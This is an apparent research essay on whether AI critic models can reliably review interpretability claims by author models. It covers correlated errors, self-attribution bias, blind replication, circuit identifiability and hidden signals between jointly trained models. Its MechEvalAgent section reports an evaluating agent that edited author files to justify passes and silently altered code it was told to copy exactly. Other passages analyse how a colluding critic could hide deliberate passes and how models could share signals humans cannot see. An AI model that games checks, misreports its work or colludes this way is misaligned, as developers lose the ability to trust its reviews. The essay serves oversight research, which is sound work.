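Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much asking many critics helps a developer avoid shared errors. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In three of the datasets, the judges had to draw an inference from short texts, for instance whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For these, the correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The fourth, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

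Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes. Suppose n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges give two effective votes when ρ, the average correlation between their errors, is about 0.44. Kohli measured the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges and used the average in the same formula to calculate the number of effective votes. On MNLI, the main dataset, the average was 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. On RewardBench, the average was 0.44.

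| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so however many judges like these are added, they are worth at most about 2.6 independent votes on MNLI, and five are already worth 1.96. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

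Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. A faulty answer key would also make models appear to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of 15 small models that estimated quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error on an item by only about 5%.

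That study also separates a model's average error on an item from the scatter between its attempts. Repeated attempts by one model scattered independently around that average, so asking again reduced the scatter. But different models' average errors on the same item were correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Running a critic several times therefore helps with careless misses but does little about a mistaken belief it shares with other models.

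### Self-attribution bias

A critic can also be too lenient because of where the work appears in its conversation. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues measured it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated the correctness and security risk of code, and the risk of actions such as forwarding an email.

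In the baseline condition, the user presented the work in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the previous-turn condition, the work appeared in one of the model's earlier replies, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. The researchers separately varied who had actually produced the work, and in some baseline prompts they stated that the model itself, or another model, had written it.

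The clearest results come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a proposed fix works. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect rater scores 1.

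| Where the code appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation, in the user's turn | 0.99 |
| An earlier turn of the model's own | 0.92 |
| The same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, counting ties as half, rose from 1% to 11%. The models inflated their ratings of broken code more than those of working code, so the bias was greatest where accurate ratings mattered most. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

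Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. Its average ratings of the same insecure code typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named that model as the author, named another model or gave no author. The bias was also much weaker when a model rated another model's code, even if that code appeared in its own earlier turn. A developer who tests her critic on a fixed set of examples from other sources could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 and miss the bias.

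This is fairly good news for an author and critic that run on the same weights. The developer can remove the cue that produces most of the bias by starting a new conversation and supplying the report as the user's material. In an online discussion of the results, Khullar points to a comparison in which models that rated code presented this way were only minimally more lenient towards their own. Deleting the author's name from the report would reduce the bias much less. The developer should also paste in the author's working log as a document, instead of asking the author to continue its conversation as a reviewer.

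The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in a long interpretability project is unknown. A new conversation also doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that learned from the published analysis that head 2.6 is a previous-token head will have that belief in every conversation. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a model looking for errors in code and documents did only slightly better in a new session than in the one that had produced them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is small and has not been peer-reviewed, but its result is what one would expect if many of the misses come from the weights.

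### One hundred claims

Suppose an author model submits 100 mechanism claims, of which 20 are wrong. An honest critic with a 30% miss rate passes 6 of the 20. If it shares the author's blind spots and this doubles its miss rate, it passes 12. Now suppose the critic doesn't share the author's blind spots, but the author made 10 of the errors deliberately and the critic colludes by passing all 10. It still misses 30% of the other 10, so it passes 13 in total.

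| Critic | Wrong claims it passes | Wrong claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 30% miss rate | 6 | 14 |
| Honest, with shared blind spots | 12 | 8 |
| Colludes on 10 deliberate errors | 13 | 7 |

The totals are too close to distinguish the last two critics. A critic that misses 60% of errors on average will often pass 10 or 14 out of 20 by chance. The developer also sees less than the table shows, because she doesn't know which claims are wrong. If both critics pass all 80 sound claims, she sees 92 passes from one and 93 from the other.

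A list of the wrong claims would better show whether shared blind spots or collusion caused them. Blind spots should produce errors where the published literature is mistaken or a familiar label is readily available, while collusion should produce errors where a false belief would serve the models. But the developer can make this list only for claims she already knows to be true or false, as when she plants the errors herself.

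The example also shows what the two camps disagree about. A critic with shared blind spots passes 6 more wrong claims than the honest critic in the first row, and a colluding critic passes 7 more. Suppose the developer is sure that her models share blind spots and thinks there is a 5% chance that the critic colludes. She should expect 6 extra wrong passes from blind spots and 0.35 from collusion. Collusion is then the larger problem only if each of its wrong passes does more than 17 times as much harm as one caused by blind spots. That is implausible for a label on a head in Pythia-160M, but it might be plausible for a claim about which component reveals that a model is lying. Blind spots can therefore cause most of the wrong passes even if collusion is the greater worry for a few claims.

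### A critic from another developer

The obvious remedy for a shared blind spot is a critic that learned different things, and some evidence suggests that a different model helps. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models from different families chose among candidate answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Their consensus picked better answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. But this compares a group with a single model, so some of the gain may come from using more models rather than different ones.

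Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, made a closer comparison, using material probably written by Claude Opus 4.6. A review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by the original model in a new session. But the two models noticed partly different errors, so one review from each found more errors than two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from its independence.

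The strongest models' errors are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula that Kohli used, their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Errors overlapped about as much between strong models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Similarly, the three most closely matched pairs among Kohli's nine judges each combined models from different companies.

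Using a reviewer from a different developer protects more against collusion than against shared errors. Two companies that train on much of the same text can easily produce models that make the same mistake about head 2.6. Collusion would require training at both companies to instil the same unintended aim of misleading developers, and shared mistakes on RewardBench are not evidence of that.

### A weaker critic

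A weaker model may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. The correlation is low partly because a model that errs a third of the time makes many mistakes that a strong model does not. That difference would have kept the correlation from going much above 0.5 even if the weak model had repeated every one of the strong model's errors, but 0.07 is far below that. The small models were also less accurate, choosing correctly between two answers 66% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

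How this trade works out depends on whether the weaker critic replaces the stronger one or joins it. Suppose a claim must get past two critics with miss rates p and q, whose misses have a correlation of ρ. The share of wrong claims that pass both is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the first critic misses 30% of wrong claims, so it alone would pass 6 of the 20. The miss rates below are invented. The correlations above zero come from Hossain and colleagues, whose judges compared answers rather than reviewed findings.

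| Second critic | Its miss rate | Correlation | Wrong claims that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able, fully independent | 30% | 0 | 1.8 |
| Equally able, from another developer | 30% | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Much weaker | 60% | 0.07 | 3.9 |

The weak critic does as well as the strong one as a second reviewer. It catches few errors, but the first critic misses most of those about as often as it misses any others. The weak critic would be a poor replacement, because on its own it would pass 12 of the 20 errors. It would also reject some sound claims. If it rejected a third of the 80, the author would have to defend about 27 claims, and someone would have to decide which defences to accept.

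How a developer combines the verdicts also matters, because in a majority vote many weak reviewers can outvote a few good ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six strong ones, the panel's effective votes on RewardBench rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong models from different companies scored 93.3% on their own. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that mixing small and strong models gave the highest accuracy, but this is true only of their other dataset.

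A developer might also use a weaker model as the second critic because it is easier to trust. If the first critic colludes on 10 deliberate errors, an honest second critic that misses 60% of errors would catch 4 of them. One that misses 30% would catch 7 if it were also honest, but the developer can't be sure of that if it is as capable as the first critic. The weaker critic would probably catch fewer than 4, because an author that sets out to mislead, unlike one making honest mistakes, can choose errors that a weak critic won't understand, such as a patching experiment whose flaw lies in how the second sentence differs from the first.

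For most claims, a strong critic from another developer, working in a new conversation, is the sensible choice. A trusted critic is worth using despite its false alarms for the few claims on which the models might have something to gain.

### The worst-case reply

Defenders of the worst-case view can accept nearly all of these measurements, because ordinary misses make a colluding critic's deliberate ones harder to detect. The more errors a critic misses by accident, the less each deliberate pass adds to its total. If the critic ordinarily misses 30% of errors, deliberately passing one wrong claim adds 0.7 to the expected number of wrong passes. If it misses 60%, doing so adds only 0.4, since the critic would probably have missed the error anyway.

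Research on shared errors also offers an innocent explanation for any particular case of suspected collusion. If two critic models from different companies both approve the same misleading account of a component that detects lies, the developer can cite good evidence that strong models tend to make the same mistakes. But the models in those studies were answering questions about general knowledge, everyday sentences and code, and had nothing obvious to gain from a wrong answer. So although the studies show that innocent errors are common, they don't establish that an error is innocent when the models would benefit from it.

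Self-attribution bias produces failures that look like collusion, even in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. Khullar and colleagues therefore argue that such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that ruling out scheming would not rule out the failures. The worst-case reply is right that a developer cannot infer honesty from an ordinary-looking miss rate. But even if she could prove that her critic had never colluded, the honest critic with shared blind spots would still have passed 12 of the 20 wrong claims.

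## The case for rerunning the experiments instead of trusting the critic

A mechanism claim is about a network the developer can run, so she can test it without asking whether the critic is honest. If a report states that ablating head 9.9 lowers the probability of the right name by at least 0.08, she can ablate the head and measure the drop. A false figure fails this test whether the critic passed it because of collusion, a shared blind spot or inability. People who take this view want reviewers to focus on repeating experiments, and they worry less about why a critic that only reads the report might get a claim wrong.

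### How MechEvalAgent checks research

Bai and colleagues put this view into practice in MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that checks research by executing code. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and receives the author's plan, report, code, data and a walkthrough of the code. If an agent did the research, MechEvalAgent also receives the instructions people gave that agent. The plan is useful because an author may quietly switch from the planned method to one that gives a more favourable result, and someone who read only the report wouldn't know.

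Specialised agents then work through yes-or-no checklists in three areas:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the author carried out the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the report gives error bars or some other measure of uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility:** whether each block of code runs and computes what the author describes, and whether another agent can repeat the experiment and get the same results.
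- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds in a new model and on a new example, and whether a new method works on a similar task. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or example, and one success is enough for a pass.

Blind replication is the most important part for collusion. The replicator, which is the same model in a new session, gets the plan and the code but not the report, reruns the experiment and writes up its own results. Another agent compares the two write-ups. The figures must agree to within 5% and the conclusions must be consistent. The agent also checks whether the replicator drew on outside sources or on memory.

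Bai and colleagues withheld the report because a replicator with access to the original figures might copy them or work backwards from them. Withholding it also makes collusion harder. A critic can protect a false figure just by not flagging it, but a blind replicator would have to produce nearly the same false figure without having seen it. The blinding is incomplete because the plan contains the hypothesis, which reveals the expected direction of the result.

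### Results on 30 research outputs

Ten of the 30 outputs were an agent's attempts to reproduce published findings, ten were an agent's answers to open questions (such as how a model represents sarcasm), and ten were code repositories from human researchers. The human experts who worked through the same checklists also reran the code.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 that the experts had missed. These counts allow a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. The experts found 67 of the 118 failures MechEvalAgent reported, or 57%. If they found the same share of all failures, there were about 153, including about 15 that neither found. The real number is probably higher, because a failure that is easy for one reviewer to spot tends to be easy for the other.

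The estimate also counts all 51 extra failures as genuine, though some may be trivial. The item with the least agreement was whether a block of code was redundant. MechEvalAgent failed authors for pasting the same block several times, which the experts usually didn't mind.

The two kinds of reviewer that could not run code averaged only about 45% agreement with the experts. This doesn't show that a critic that only reads will pass more misleading claims. The restricted reviewers tended to fail too many items, and a reviewer can't tell from a report alone whether the code runs. A developer worried about collusion is concerned about a critic that passes too many.

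The full system was also strict, finding at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the outputs, often a missing package or an array of the wrong shape, and at least one coherence failure in 80%, most often a lack of statistical tests. Rejecting every output with a failure would leave almost nothing, so a developer has to decide which failures count against the claim itself.

### The acronym circuit

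One failure did affect the evidence for a claim. An agent trying to explain how a model predicts the letters of an acronym reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The blind replicator got 0.72, and the gap exceeded the 5% tolerance in all three of MechEvalAgent's runs. The results differed because the agent's code calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the agent didn't mention, while the replicator followed the instructions and used the whole dataset.

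The human experts found nothing wrong with this output. A critic reading the report would have been even less likely to notice a problem, because 0.66 is plausible and the report didn't mention the subset. The omission was probably careless, since the full dataset gave a better result and the author gained nothing by leaving the subset out of the report. Blind replication would also have exposed a subset that made the result look better.

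Rerunning the experiments would not have exposed the imagined report on head 2.6, although that report also rests on 20 examples. In the acronym case, the replicator had a larger dataset and instructions to use it. For head 2.6, the 20 template sentences are the whole dataset, so the replicator would run all of them, get the same attention weights, and confirm the result.

### Limits of the study

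Three experts, all authors of the study, did all the human evaluation. Only one of them judged each output, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed, which makes it hard to say whether 80% agreement is good. They also rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but this is weaker evidence because they helped build it.

The experts were still useful, and one caught an error that MechEvalAgent had missed. An agent had reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as though it covered a whole multilingual task, but the figure came from translation alone. In another output, the experts criticised an agent for switching to a larger GPT-2 model without justification, but MechEvalAgent found that the code switched only after the first model failed to load.

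None of the 30 outputs came from an author known to be trying to mislead. The study measures how well rerunning catches mistakes and overclaiming, and an author that wanted to deceive would presumably make sure its code ran.

### Circuits with known answers

A rerun would be more convincing if the reviewer could compare the claim with the truth. Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, that allows this comparison. Its networks were compiled into transformers from short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Earlier researchers then retrained them to make their weights look more natural while preserving what each component does. The benchmark has 84 of these circuits, with 163 components in total, and Khan and colleagues labelled each component from the original program. The circuits can also supply test reports for a critic.

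The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal with an intervention such as ablation or patching. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times per component. It then assigns the component one of five role tags and writes a description. Two models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role tag | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) |
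|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 |

The best tag accuracy is 79%, well above the 44% an agent would score by always choosing the most common tag. The description scores are lower because an agent can pick the right tag and still get the details wrong. People rated the test plans on a sample of 17 components.

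The three stronger models rarely proposed anything their observations didn't support. Most of their failures came when they had to test their proposals.

The models also often reached the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, Claude's accuracy on whole tasks fell from 75% to 65% and GPT-5.4's only from 63% to 60%. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of them. In four cases, it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. This is a good argument for rerunning experiments, since a reviewer who asks for the experiment will at least find out if none was run.

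### A confirmed result can support the wrong claim

One of the benchmark's networks reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An early component marks each letter as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not. An attention head then attends equally to all positions so far and averages the marks. For the sequence c, x, a, the output at the third position is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

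HyVE correctly concluded that the head computes a running fraction, but it added that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions, which is false. As a test, it planned to replace the head's output with an average value and see how the network's answers changed. The answers should get worse whether the head attends equally to all positions or mainly to the "x" positions, so repeating this ablation would not show which account is right. Reading the attention weights on one sequence would have shown that.

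Rerunning code doesn't show whether a test fits a claim. Someone still has to judge that, and people also find it hard. Khan and colleagues had two annotators rate the agents' work and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.83 on whether a description was correct but only 0.37 on whether a plan tested its hypothesis. On a larger sample covering two of the models, agreement on the plans was 0.46.

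A single ablation can also mislead when it shows no effect. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit that the language model Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Head 16.1 attends to the third number, but ablating it didn't affect accuracy. HyVE then hypothesized that the head is a backup, and ablating it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31 did reduce accuracy further. An author that stopped after the first experiment could have reported that the head does nothing, and a replicator rerunning that experiment would have agreed.

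The results on that circuit are also a reason not to rely too much on benchmark scores. Gemini had the highest description score on the benchmark, but it correctly described only one of the circuit's ten components, while Claude got eight right. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same experiments

A better experiment would have settled the question in these examples, but sometimes no standard experiment does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network, which they call identifiability. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second,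 or the second without the first".

They then searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on its own and found 85. For each of these circuits, they counted the ways to assign its neurons logic gates consistent with their activity. The average was about 536 per circuit, which makes 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. To test an algorithm, they changed one of its intermediate values, made the matching change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

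A network this small has little in common with a language model. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, so a network that has to use its neurons for many purposes may have fewer competing explanations. But when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

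Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for small sets of connections that could do the IOI task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again, penalising overlap with the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and each gave the right name every time. Removing either set cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. So two rival reports could each present a different set, with evidence that it is sufficient and that the task fails without it.

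The search looked for sets of connections that can do the task, which doesn't show that the whole model relies on them. Two different sets may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits looked different, but they worked on each other's inputs. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers confirmed that their tests could tell separate mechanisms apart by training small networks that used two of them.

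A developer who only needs to know what a circuit computes can tolerate some disagreement about which connections belong to it. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similarly pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. That seems right for a label on a head in a small model. It is less reassuring for a component that might reveal lying, because two accounts that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one that matters. An author model that prefers one account could choose it while reporting only true results.

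Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the scoring method can affect the score more than the circuit does. When a component has at least one selected outgoing connection, some researchers keep all of its outgoing connections, while others keep only the selected ones. Keeping them all raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A replicator that copies the author's scoring method will reproduce the inflated figure.

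### Who reruns the experiment

MechEvalAgent is itself built from language-model agents, so it moves some of the developer's trust from the critic to the replicator. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the author's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. When Bai and colleagues told it to copy code and run it exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without saying so. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use ambiguous checklist items as a reason to pass. They describe these behaviors as problems with following instructions, and nothing suggests collusion, but a replicator trying to protect the author would do the same things.

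Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, limited file access, and version control that records every change. A developer can go further by having an ordinary program run the routine steps, since it has no stake in the result.

| Step | Can a fixed script do it? | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Run the author's code on a read-only copy | Yes | Repair missing packages |
| Compare the new figures with the reported ones | Yes | Set the tolerance |
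| Count the examples used and compare with the plan | Yes, if the plan gives the number | Ask for the number if it is missing |
| Measure attention or ablation effects on new text | Yes, for common types of claim | Choose where the text comes from |
| Turn the claim into a prediction that could fail | No | Write the prediction, or approve the author's |
| Decide whether the test rules out rival accounts | No | Think of the rivals |

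Counting the examples would have revealed the acronym problem without any model's help. A script can't repair unfamiliar code, so an agent may still have to get it running. The developer can then use a script to record the agent's changes and run the repaired code, so that the agent never handles the final figures.

The last two rows need a person's judgement. In Bai and colleagues' study, people took an average of 1.0 hour to evaluate an agent's attempt to reproduce known work and 2.3 hours to evaluate its work on an open question. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for either. If scripts do the first four steps, the person can spend her time on the prediction and the alternatives to it. An author model can suggest both, but she should write or approve the prediction before she sees the results.

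### Testing head 2.6 on text the author did not choose

If head 2.6 is a previous-token head, it should give the most attention to the previous token nearly every time on ordinary text. Suppose the reviewer decides in advance that "nearly every time" means at least 80%, and a script then picks 20 passages at random from the Pile. If the true rate is the 42% that Haklay and colleagues measured, she should expect about 8 passages to fit the label. The chance that 16 or more fit, enough for the claim to pass, is less than one in a thousand.

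Twenty random passages would expose a false claim even if the author's 20 template sentences supported it perfectly. Adding more template sentences would not help. A script should draw the passages after the author submits the report, so that the author can't adapt the claim to them and a colluding critic can't pick convenient ones.

An author model may try new prompts without varying them enough. The agent in Haklay and colleagues' study wrote new sentences to test its ideas, and their published examples include a conversation in a park and a company sending a proposal to a client. These are sensible variations, but each still has two parties, with one doing something that involves the other.

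The author could reply that it meant the label to apply only to the IOI task. That would be fair if the report had stated that limit, and the developer would then know not to rely on the label elsewhere. Even within one task, a circuit may not work on a new kind of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from different versions of the same task, such as IOI with three people instead of two. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw circuits transfer well when only token frequency changed, so a reviewer probably learns more from changing a sentence's structure than from changing its names.

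Testing on random text works for head 2.6 because the head so often behaves differently from its label. It would work badly for a component that signals lying but that the author describes as responding to unusual wording. If only one passage in a thousand would show the difference, a random sample of 150 has an 86% chance of containing none. Someone has to suspect that the component tracks false answers and write prompts that make the network give them. If the developer leaves that to the critic, she is relying on its honesty again.

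## Whether a report can carry signals between models, and what paraphrasing removes

A developer who has to rely on the critic's honesty can still limit what reaches the critic from the author. The critic usually receives only the report, perhaps with a log. The report might contain a shared signal, which is a feature, such as an odd phrase or the order of the examples, that conveys information to the critic without the human reader noticing.

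Two models could come to treat such a feature alike for any of three reasons. Developers may have trained them together, so that each adapted to the other. They may come from the same base model and have the same associations between words. Or each may work out what the other would do in its place. This last method requires no signal, so the developer has nothing to remove.

### Two models trained to agree

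*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretability tool from Anthropic in which two models are trained together to translate between activations and English. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a network's state at one layer and one position in the text. The first model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in a few short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

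Training reduces the loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, and its reward for each description is higher the smaller its partner's error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A pair that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. If returning the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

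The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model reading them would probably be tracking. Both models first train on these summaries, which brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose, which means the text was carrying more information to the other model even though nobody else could read it.

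Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readable descriptions also carried hidden information. If a description carries information in its exact wording, rewriting it should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the description to two or three sentences reduced FVE substantially, but both of these rewrites also discarded readable information. The researchers found little evidence of hidden encoding, though they think enough further training would probably produce it.

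*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports scores from a similar test on a publicly released pair built for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Grammatical words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
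| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

Paraphrasing probably lowers accuracy a little whatever the text, so the 11% that it removes may not be a hidden code. Dingeto reports that the reconstructor scored 0.27 when given the original input text instead of a description, and 0.24 when given a paraphrase of that text. That is about the same proportional loss, on text that no model had been trained to write for a partner.

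### False descriptions that still work

A description can survive paraphrasing and still be false. In August 2026, Zhang and Turner tested how much an autoencoder of this kind depends on its warm start. They trained one pair for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way. For a second pair, they had Claude write warm-start descriptions that were related to each text but false, and kept the rest of the training the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also discusses this experiment.

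| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" means true of the text the model was reading, since nobody has a true account of the activation itself. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the statements on 1,000 texts. The second pair performed almost the same as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal pair was hardly reliable either, though a larger model might do better.

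Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few true details can help the reconstructor a lot. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a great deal. A pair trained only on the closing paragraph of each description reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way. The second pair described a passage on strength training as being about a book on exercise programmes. If the verbaliser makes the same kind of mistake about similar texts, the reconstructor can learn what kind of text the mistake indicates.

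Dingeto found clear cases of the second kind in a toy setting. Small networks read stories built from a template, so the correct description of each story was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser's description placed her at a market with a mirror, and changing either false word made the reconstruction worse. Such codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbaliser. In the parts of the description that carried codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so a generally worse reconstructor would not explain the drop.

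Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes it correctly. If the model that writes the description and the model that reconstructs the activation both use a word in the same wrong sense, the reconstruction can still succeed, but a person who reads the description will be misled.

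None of this is collusion, because neither model had judged a statement misleading and passed it anyway, and neither had anything to gain from a reader's false belief. The training rewarded them for a match, regardless of truth, and removed wording that did not help the match. In another of Zhang and Turner's experiments, every warm-start description ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, and the verbaliser dropped it within 100 training steps.

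### When a critic's approval is the reward

Developers could unintentionally create a similar pressure between an author and a critic. If they reward the author each time the critic passes one of its claims, the author will learn to write what the critic passes, including wording that the critic overrates. If the critic stays fixed, only the author adapts, and it becomes good at getting claims past that particular critic.

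The setup is more like the autoencoder when the critic also learns and its reward rises with the author's. This could happen if developers scored the two as a team by how many findings reached a human, or trained the critic to agree with the pair's earlier verdicts. A private convention that leads to a pass would then be rewarded as much as good evidence. The critic would pass misleading claims because of features in the report that its human reader could not see, even if neither model had a plan or motive to collude.

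A critic rewarded for matching known answers has an incentive not to collude, because it loses reward when it passes a false claim. Training it this way requires claims whose truth the developer already knows, such as those about the compiled circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark. The developer can also use Dingeto's check and give the same reports to a critic that never trained with the model that wrote them. If this critic is about as good at recognising sound claims but rejects many false ones that the usual critic passes, the joint training is a likely cause.

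The simplest precaution is to train the two models separately, which leaves only what they have in common from the start.

### What a shared base model can transmit

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise the main experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

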